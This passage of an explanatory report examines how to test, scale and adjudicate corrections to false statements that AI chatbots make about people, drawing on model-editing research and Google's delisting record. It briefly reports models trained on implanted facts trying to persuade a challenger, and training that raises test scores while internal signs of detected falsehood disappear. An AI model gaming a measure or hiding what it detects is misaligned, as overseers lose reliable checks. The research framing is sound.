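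Measurements inside one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, suggest that it still detected the error. The false words were about as unexpected to the model inside a task as on their own, but the request shifted its attention away from them as it produced a response. Adding a "correct this" signal to its internal activity raised its correction rate on these cases from zero to 58%.

The false statements in this study came from the user, but a test of whether a correction took hold has to leave the false claim out of the task. Suppose a recruiter pastes in notes that mention the bookkeeper's supposed conviction and asks for a summary. If the model repeats the claim, the company's repair has not necessarily failed, because the claim came from the notes. The tester could instead ask for a short profile of the bookkeeper for a conference programme, or a ranking of five applicants that includes her, and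 check whether the model mentions fraud or her rank suffers.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues combined many of these tests to measure what they call belief depth. They compared three methods of implanting 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For editing, they split each story into single sentences and inserted these with AlphaEdit. The third method was further training on 40,000 generated documents.

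The facts ranged from plausible news to nonsense. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how widely the model applied this one, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentions the baking temperature, but a model that believed the new figure should use it in all three.

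Prompting and generated documents both did well here, and AlphaEdit did badly. A second model judged whether each response fitted the true or the implanted fact. It left out unclear cases, so the scores exclude answers in which the fact made no visible difference.

The second group of tests challenged the implanted claim. The researchers told the model it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Only the absurd claims were fragile. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text.

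More thinking time made little difference. In a test, Qwen3-32B changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, even when instructed to look for contradictions.

In the third group of tests, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. It mostly classified the newly implanted claims as true and the old ones as false, whether the facts were implanted through prompting or documents. A stricter probe, whose training included implanted facts, still identified most of the falsehoods. It missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about other recent events. The claims it identified are not proven to be ones the model disbelieves, since the probe may have picked up on the style of the generated documents.

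A correction about a private person resembles the plausible claims in this study more than the absurd ones, so the results are encouraging for repairs that use generated documents. They also suggest that private notes in the prompt may fail when someone questions them. For example, a note that says the bookkeeper has no convictions may work until a client replies, "Are you sure? I heard there was a trial."

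Sutradhar and Roger tested almost this situation on a model they had trained to accept notes in its prompt. After the model answered, the user asked whether it was sure and then claimed that authoritative sources disagreed with the answer. The trained model kept to the facts in its notes more often than an ordinary model did, but less often than models that had learned the same facts from documents.

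They also found that a test becomes less reliable once a company trains on it. When they rewarded the model for using a note without mentioning it, its scores rose, but they warn that these scores are harder to trust because the training targeted the measure itself. As a separate check, they translated the activity in the model's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these terms came up often when it processed a false note. In the trained model, they came up no more often for false notes than for true facts.

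### Whether a correction lasts

Weight edits can fade as the company adds later ones, as Lyu and colleagues found with AlphaEdit. Yang and colleagues inserted 100 corrections into Llama-3-8B with MEMIT in five batches, retesting the earlier batches each time. The first batch worked well initially but declined sharply as they added the others. After 1,000 corrections inserted one at a time, six editing methods averaged about 9% on the corrected questions across three models. A single fine-tuning method accounted for most of that, and the other five averaged about 3%. A requester therefore has to repeat her tests from time to time.

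Evidence about later fine-tuning is more indirect. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, false capitals survived further training on text that left those countries out, so a true fact might survive unrelated training too. But later training can change how readily a model gives facts that nobody was trying to change. Staufer compared the basic version of Llama 3.1 with the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. The second version gave most kinds of personal fact more reliably, but its score for sex or gender dropped almost to zero. A correction therefore needs testing again after later training.

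Removal may be less durable than it looks. Staufer cites several studies in which further training or carefully designed prompts recovered information that unlearning had supposedly erased. This matters more to someone who wants a leaked address removed than to the bookkeeper, whose clients have no reason to use such prompts.

Companies often run compressed copies of a model to save money, so a test on one copy may not apply to another. Staufer found that storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference to memorised facts, but that there was a steep decline at 2 bits. This suggests that ordinary compression preserves most memorised facts, although a correction made through a small weight edit might be lost more easily than a fact the model learned in its main training.

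The company has to repeat its weight edits or add its generated documents again for each new model version. A new version may also produce new false accusations, as Robby Starbuck says a later Google model did. Test results should therefore always include the date and, if possible, the exact model version.

### How many clean answers are enough

Because the software draws each answer at random, a rare false claim can easily stay out of sight. If the claim appears in a share $p$ of answers, the chance that $n$ separate answers are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean answers to push this chance down to 5%:

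$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)}$$

For a rate of 2%, this gives $n = 149$.

| Clean answers in a row | Rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above about 26% |
| 30 | Above about 9.5% |
| 149 | 2% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

If the bookkeeper asks ten times and never sees the word "fraud", the chatbot might still be accusing her in a quarter of its answers. She has to start a new chat each time and switch off any memory feature, because otherwise earlier answers influence later ones and the formula does not apply.

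The 149 answers cover one question, in one language, on one version of the model. Suppose she wants to test ten wordings in Dutch, French and English, with web search on and off, on two versions of the model. That makes $10 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 120$ combinations, or 17,880 answers if she collects 149 for each. At a minute per answer, this would take her about 300 hours.

She could save time by spreading 149 questions at random over all the combinations, but the result would then apply only to the average across them. If the model made the accusation every time in one combination, such as a particular French question with search off, and never in the other 119, she would miss it about 29% of the time.

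The tester should decide beforehand how many false answers she will accept, because even a very good repair would almost certainly fail a test that allowed none across all the combinations. If the model still repeated the false claim once in a thousand answers, it would give about 18 false answers in 17,880. Allowing one false answer per combination, while still ruling out a rate of 2%, takes 236 answers per combination instead of 149.

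Software makes this testing much cheaper. At half a cent per answer, the 17,880 answers would cost about $90 per requester. For 10,000 requesters, each round of tests would cost nearly $900,000, which might be more than the cost of generating documents for all of them. Grading the answers would cost extra.

A company that has the weights can calculate the probability the model assigns to a false sentence, as Staufer's method does, instead of waiting for the sentence to appear in an answer. One calculation can then replace hundreds of answers. This works only for wordings of the accusation that the engineers think of, so they would still need some freely written answers to find the others.

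### Who can run which test

| Tester | Tests within reach | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Requester with a chat window | All the question-and-answer tests, a few dozen times each | Whether the model, a fetched page or a filter produced the clean answer |
| Outside auditor with paid access to the model | The same tests, thousands of times | Internal activity, training data and usually the model as it was before the repair |
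| Regulator | Whatever it can order the company to run or hand over | Problems it does not know to ask about |
| Company | All of them | Very little |

The bookkeeper would recognise an error about herself at once, while a grader who knows only about the fraud claim would overlook an invented bankruptcy. Before she starts testing, she should switch off the setting that lets OpenAI train on her chats, since hundreds of them may contain her name next to the word "fraud".

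An auditor can test the model through its programming interface, where OpenAI's name blocks had no effect in 2024. If the interface still produces the accusation and the app does not, the company has probably only added a filter. Some interfaces also provide enough information about word probabilities to apply Staufer's method. But an auditor who arrives after the repair usually has no earlier measurement to compare with, so it would help if requesters saved dated copies of their chats before complaining.

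Article 58 of the GDPR lets a European data protection authority demand information from a company and access to its equipment. In Holmen's case, Ireland's Data Protection Commission could order OpenAI to ask the model about him a few hundred times, with search and filters off, and report every answer. This test, which noyb's complaint lacks, would cost a few dollars.

The most sensitive checks require the model's weights from before and after a repair. Liu and colleagues' check, for example, compares a model's internal vectors on inputs close to the edited fact. The company is also best placed to test answers about bystanders, like the dentist Eva Brandt. But it has an interest in good results, and its engineers could train the model on the test questions, deliberately or not. A regulator or auditor could prevent this by writing the questions and keeping them secret until the repair is finished.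 The company would then run them on the model its customers use.

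## What search-engine delisting shows about handling requests in bulk

No AI company has published a record of how it handles large numbers of requests from people disputing statements about themselves. The closest parallel is Google's record with search results. In May 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Google Spain case that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their own name (delisting). Google began taking requests at the end of that month and has since decided on millions of links.

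### Who asks, and how often they succeed

In *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019) analysed the delisting requests Google received in the five years to May 2019. They all worked for Google, and outsiders cannot check the individual decisions, but no other study has had such detailed data. In that time, 502,648 requesters, or about one for every thousand Europeans, asked Google to delist 3.2 million web addresses. Google agreed to delist 44.5% of the addresses.

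More recent totals are rougher. Zee Business' *FB, X & YouTube pages most delisted from Google Search* cites the security firm Surfshark's count of more than 5.6 million pages submitted for delisting over eight years, about half of which Google delisted. In October 2026, Tokarz's *Polacy chcą usuwać swoje dane z Google. Tylu wniosków jeszcze nie było* reported nearly 250,000 requests from across Europe, covering more than 700,000 addresses, apparently since the start of the year. If so, that is over 70,000 addresses a month, up from an average of about 47,000 between 2015 and 2019.

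In Poland, the monthly number of reported pages nearly doubled between July and September 2026. Tokarz attributes this to education campaigns and to a public fight over fake advertisements between the big platforms and Rafał Brzoska, who runs the parcel company InPost. So the number of requests depends on how many people have heard of the right as well as on how many harmful pages exist.

Bertram and colleagues' breakdown by type of requester starts in January 2016:

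| Requester | Share of addresses | Share delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| Minors | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Public figures outside government | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Politicians and officials | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Companies | 2.2% | 0% |
| People acting for someone who has died | 0.4% | 24.3% |

About 29% of the addresses led to social media or directories of contact details, and Google delisted just over half of these. Another 21% led to news or government sites, but Google delisted only 34.5% of the news pages and 19.1% of the government pages.

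The thousand most active requesters, mostly law firms and reputation agencies, submitted 16.3% of the addresses but obtained 23.4% of the delistings. Google delisted about 64% of the addresses they submitted, against 41% of those submitted by everyone else. The professionals may have had better cases, but they also knew what Google wanted to see. If AI companies had to judge correction requests, professionals would probably have a similar advantage over people like the bookkeeper in Ghent.

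### How Google decides

Requesters have to give Google the exact address of each page, the name people search for, and an explanation of how the page relates to them. They also have to verify their identity, though not necessarily with a government document. According to Bertram and colleagues, at least one person reviews every request, and software makes none of the decisions. The reviewers consider whether the request is valid, who is asking, what the page contains and who published it.

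In the first two months of delisting, the median decision took 85 days because reviewers were still working out what counted as inaccurate, irrelevant or excessive. From 2017 the median was six days per address. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each address, which is a guess, today's volume would require roughly 80 full-time reviewers, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

But most of these decisions do not require Google to find out what is true. A person in a senior position at a major company asked Google to delist an article about their long prison sentence for attempted fraud. Google refused because the crime was serious and relevant to the person's profession. Another person asked it to delist a report of their acquittal on a domestic violence charge, and Google agreed. Neither page's content was in dispute, so the reviewers only had to weigh privacy against the public's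 interest in the page.

Google is much less confident when the truth is in dispute. In its *Right to be forgotten overview*, it admits that it is badly placed to judge whether a page's claims about someone are true, because it cannot call witnesses or take sworn evidence as a court can. It asks requesters for reliable evidence and gives a lot of weight to court rulings in their favour.

A court in Milan has ordered Google to change its procedure for handling delisting requests by 15 November 2026, in a case brought by members of Algopolio, an Italian digital rights association (Sky TG24, *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google*, 2026). Google must let people submit documents and must explain refusals in a way they can understand (Adnkronos, *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google di modificare*, 2026). The court objected to overly standardised,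 automated responses (Telecompaper, *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*). Google said that it would appeal and that dedicated teams carefully examine each case.

Both sides could be right, since a person can make a decision and then send a template to explain it. OpenAI's reply to Arve Hjalmar Holmen was also a template, according to noyb. If other courts follow the Milan court, companies will have to spend more time on each request, and handling requests in bulk will take more work than Google's six-day median suggests.

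### What a link has that a model belief lacks

Google delists a link by recording that its address must not appear in searches for a particular name, and the requester can check the result with a single search. A model's belief has no such address. The nearest thing OpenAI accepts is a link to a chat, which identifies one answer but not the many differently worded prompts that could produce the same claim.

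People often get delisting requests wrong, even though they can identify a page by its web address. Google has rejected 25.8% of requests since 2016 because the requester made a mistake, such as entering "facebook.com" instead of the address of a particular profile. Someone who complains about a chatbot has to describe something much vaguer than a web address.

Delisting is also easy to reverse. The page stays on the web, so Google can restore the link after a wrong decision. The damage in the meantime is limited because users can still find the page with searches that do not include the person's name. If a company accepts a false correction and changes its training data, however, it cannot undo the change until it trains another model.

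Finally, delisting only hides search results. Google never has to write a true sentence about the requester, so twelve years of requests show little about how well a company would do that. They are a better guide to output filters and to keeping false pages out of retrieval.

Like correcting AI models, though, delisting can take more than one request. If another website copies a delisted article, the requester has to ask again because the copy has a new address. She also has to write separately to every other search engine, as the bookkeeper would have to write to every AI company.

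### Proving that something never happened

The EU's highest court has ruled on who has to prove what when a requester says a page is false. In Case C-460/20, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's investment model and, they said, contained false claims. Google refused, partly because it did not know whether the articles were accurate.

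The court held that the requester must show that the information, or more than a minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. But he only has to provide evidence that he can reasonably be expected to find, and does not need to have won a case against the publisher. If the evidence is sufficient, the search engine must delist the page, and freedom of expression no longer justifies keeping it listed. The search engine does not have to look for facts itself. If the inaccuracy is not obvious, it may refuse the request, and the requester can then go to a regulator or a court. Once the search engine knows of such proceedings, it must warn users about them.

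That case was about erasure. The closest ruling on rectification is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025). According to the court's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), an Iranian refugee in Hungary had submitted medical certificates stating that his gender identity was male, but the asylum register still listed him as female. The ruling allows an authority to ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required", but not to make the correction depend on proof of surgery.

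Although neither case involved a chatbot, together they suggest that a person asking a chatbot company for a correction has to send the evidence she can reasonably get, and that the company may not demand more. How well this standard works for an invented event depends on what evidence the event would have left. Holmen could show that his sons are alive. The bookkeeper could send a certificate from the criminal records office. It might not list old or foreign convictions, but she could hardly be expected to collect certificates from every country.

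Jonathan Turley's problem is harder because no office certifies that a professor has never been accused of harassment. But he could show that the Washington Post article ChatGPT cited does not exist. That would remove the only stated reason for believing the harassment happened, though it would not prove that it didn't.

For invented claims, then, a company could ask what the statement is based on instead of whether the event took place. The bookkeeper can't answer that, but the company can, at least in part, by searching the web and news archives for a source. If it finds none, it should stop its chatbot from making the claim. This goes further than C-460/20, which doesn't require search engines to look for facts, but a chatbot writes the claim itself instead of linking to what other people have written. The Munich court relied on a similar difference when it held that Google should have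 compared its AI Overview with the pages behind it.

This approach fails when the requester disputes a source that exists. A man may deny a quotation that appears in a real newspaper, and neither he nor the AI company may be able to settle the matter. The Court of Justice would send him to a regulator or a judge. In the meantime, the chatbot could attribute the quotation to the newspaper and mention that he disputes it, which is roughly the warning the court requires search engines to give.

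Some claims also concern two people. Suppose a chatbot says that a woman's business partner stole from her. He asks the company to remove the claim, but she insists it is true. The claim is personal data about both of them, so correcting it for him might make the model less accurate about her.

### Requests that hide the truth

Bertram and colleagues describe two requesters who tried to deceive Google. One had been convicted of domestic violence twice within five years. This requester told Google that the first conviction was "spent", meaning that local law no longer held it against them, and claimed that every page in the request was about that conviction, without mentioning the second. A reviewer noticed, and Google refused the request.

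In the other, more worrying case, a businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google documents that appeared to confirm his acquittal, and Google delisted 150 links. He later asked it to delist pages about another conviction, for forging court documents about the acquittal. The reviewers rechecked his original documents, found that they were forged, and restored all 150 links.

Google caught him only because a later request gave him away. If he had stopped after the first 150, the links might still be missing. Successful lies go undetected, so two documented cases among half a million requesters are almost no evidence of how common such lies are.

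A dishonest correction request could do more harm than a dishonest delisting request. The article about the fraud is still on the web after a delisting, but a chatbot given a false correction might assure potential clients that the man has no convictions, and they may regard the chatbot as neutral. So it would make sense for a company to require better evidence before its model states something in the requester's favour than before it stops repeating a claim.

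People with old convictions can also honestly ask for links to be delisted, because the right to delisting covers true information that is no longer relevant. A correction request covers only false statements, so someone who wants a true conviction kept out of a chatbot's answers should ask for removal instead. A company that handles both kinds of request through one form should check which kind it is granting.

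Google's safeguards only partly carry over to AI:

- Proof of identity stops people who pretend to be someone else, but not people who lie about themselves.
- Google used to tell website owners which of their pages it had delisted, so that a publisher who knew better could respond. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024) reports that the notices no longer identify the pages. For an invented claim, there is no publisher to notify in the first place.
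- Human reviewers can spot contradictions within a request, as they did in the domestic violence case, but they can't easily tell a good forgery from a real document.

A company could demand more evidence, but this mostly hurts honest people. Suppose 950 honest people and 50 liars send requests. A lenient company grants all 1,000. A strict one requires an official document, which half of the honest people can provide and ten of the liars can forge. The strict rule stops 40 lies but turns away 475 honest people, or about twelve for every lie it stops. That might be worthwhile if the disputed claim is a conviction for child abuse, but probably not if it is a job title.

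### Requests that AI helps to write

The effort of writing a request used to limit how many people sent one, but AI has largely removed that limit. Brennan (June 2026) reported in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that Ireland's regulator was getting many more complaints because people were writing them with AI. The commissioners asked people to "submit something short and to the point". The regulator still has to decide Schrems's and Holmen's complaints, so a longer queue could delay corrections.

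Organisations also report a meaningful rise in the number and complexity of requests for copies of personal data, according to *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests* (Judge-Raza and Parsons, 2026). Many of the AI-written requests are long, unclear and wrong about the law, and some confuse the right of access with other rights. The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, issued guidance on AI-written requests on 11 November 2026. Organisations must treat them like any other request. They normally have one month to reply, and can take up to two more only if the request is complex. Length and repetition alone do not prove complexity. An organisation can refuse a request only with objective evidence of, for example, a pattern of repeated requests or an intention to harass.

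The guidance concerns access requests, but the GDPR sets the same time limits for rectification. So a company could not turn the bookkeeper away just because a chatbot wrote her letter. She may need the help, since many people are unsure how to submit a request, and a chatbot can answer most of their questions. But it can also write a convincing letter for a convicted fraudster, or add a detail to the bookkeeper's letter that she never mentioned and doesn't notice.

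Spam requests from automated systems inflated Google's delisting figures until July 2017, when the company stopped counting them, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*.

Copyright shows what can happen when sending requests takes almost no effort. Van der Sar, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, found that copyright holders had reported another 3.4 billion addresses to Google in about seven months of 2026, thousands of times more than Europeans submitted for delisting. Most of the addresses from November's top sender, the parent company of Pornhub, were not in Google's search index. Google can presumably cope because software can look up an address instantly, but an AI company could not use such a lookup to check whether a woman in Ghent has a conviction.

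AI could also help companies handle the requests they receive. A model could summarise a rambling letter, search for sources and suggest a decision, leaving a person to check the difficult cases. This would cut the cost per request, but a company that relied on it too heavily might face the Milan court's objection to automated replies.

### How many people ask AI companies for corrections

California requires very large companies to publish how many privacy requests they receive each year, including requests to correct data. These figures should give some idea of how often people use their right to correction.

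| Company and year | Correction requests | Deletion requests | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 76,626 | 751,976 | All users worldwide |
| xAI, 2025 | 0 | 65 | Californians who contacted its privacy team |
| Google, 2024 | 0 | 27 | People who contacted Google directly |
| Oracle, 2025 | 4 | 1,159 | Californians |

OpenAI granted 98.6% of its correction requests at least in part, more than twice the share of addresses that Google delisted between 2014 and 2019. This is another sign that most of the requests concerned account details, since a company that had to decide thousands of times whether somebody was a criminal would surely refuse more often.

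The other figures are close to zero. xAI reports that no Californian asked its privacy team for a correction in 2025, the year it lost a case in Hamburg over a false statement by its chatbot Grok. Google's *California Privacy Rights Report* also shows no correction requests for 2024. Oracle is a useful comparison because it is mainly a business software company. Its *CCPA Annual Consumer Privacy Reporting* shows that even there, people asked for deletion almost 300 times as often as for correction.

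These numbers exclude complaints made in other ways, such as through Gemini's "Report legal issue" button or a lawyer. They also come from California, where the right to correction is fairly new. Still, the near absence of correction requests is striking, given that Google receives tens of thousands of delisting requests a month from Europe. One likely reason is that people who look themselves up on Google see the same link every time, whereas a chatbot's false claim may appear only in someone else's conversation.

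### From 100,000 false beliefs to 300 corrections

A simple calculation shows how much gets lost between a false belief and a lasting correction. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a model holds a false belief about each of $N = 100{,}000$ people, that 5% of them find out, that 20% of those ask for a correction, that the company grants half of the requests and that 60% of the repairs hold. The number of people with a lasting correction is then

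$$N \times 0.05 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 \times 0.60 = 300$$

or 0.3% of those affected. The last column of the table gives the result if one stage worked perfectly and the others stayed as they were.

| Stage | Assumed rate | People remaining | Lasting corrections if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the false claim | 5% | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Asks for a correction | 20% | 1,000 | 1,500 |
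| Company grants it | 50% | 500 | 600 |
| Repair holds | 60% | 300 | 500 |

Finding the claim matters most, because 95,000 people drop out at that stage. Even if everyone who found an error asked for a correction, every request succeeded and every repair held, only 5,000 people would end up with a lasting correction. Better weight edits, which have attracted far more research than the other stages, would add at most 200 people to the total.

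The invented 50% rate is close to Google's delisting rate, and the invented 60% success rate for repairs is within the range that Li and colleagues measured when edited models wrote their own answers. The invented 5% may be too high, given how few of Staufer and Morehouse's participants chose to check convictions.

The calculation treats the stages as independent and counts every person equally, and both choices probably make individual requests look less effective than they are. A false belief that a model repeats in most of its answers is easier to discover than one it mentions occasionally, and people are more likely to complain about an invented murder than a wrong birthday. The people who notice errors are also often the ones many users ask about. If users asked about each of the 300 corrected people fifty times as often as about each of the others, the corrections would cover about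 13% of all questions about the 100,000 people, not 0.3%.

More people would find errors if companies made checking easier. A chatbot could offer a page where users verify their identity and see the model's answers to standard questions about them. Most of the people Staufer and Morehouse surveyed were interested in such a tool. The rise in Polish delisting requests also suggests that publicity can increase demand within a few months. But raising the first rate from 5% to 10% would still produce only 600 lasting corrections. A general improvement that removed 1% of the false beliefs would help 1,000 people without any of them having to ask.

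### False beliefs that nobody can ask to correct

The calculation starts with living people who have the right to complain. Many false beliefs concern something else.

The dead are the clearest case. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as information about a living person, so a widow cannot use the GDPR to correct an invented crime by her late husband. National law sometimes fills the gap. Manatt's *Remember the Right to Be Forgotten?* mentions a woman in Finland who asked Google to delist a forum page that accused her dead husband of several sex crimes, and Google did so under Finnish law. Her children might be able to make the same request, but no one is left to make one for a man who died in 1850.

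Companies have no rights under the GDPR either, and Google delisted none of the 40,575 addresses they submitted between January 2016 and May 2019. Companies can sometimes rely on other laws, as the publishers in Munich did. Looser groups are worse off. If a model believes that bookkeepers in Ghent are unusually dishonest, they may all lose clients, but no individual bookkeeper can easily claim that the belief is about her.

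Data protection law gives no one a right to have an AI model's errors about general facts of science, law or history corrected. A model that says certain records must be kept for at least one year, when an EU directive requires two, could get a business into trouble. The EU has published a correction, but neither the EU nor the business can use data protection law to make an AI company use it. The same applies to the false story about mass arson arrests during the Australian bushfires, which names no one. Anyone may report such an error, but the company does not have to answer, and the person reporting it may know less about the subject than the model does.

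Some people have no reason to request a correction they are entitled to. If a chatbot credits a consultant with a doctorate he never earned, or omits his criminal conviction, he is unlikely to complain. The error harms his clients, but they cannot request a correction to data about him. A system that depends on individual requests would therefore remove unflattering errors much more often than flattering ones, and models' descriptions of people would gradually become somewhat too favorable.
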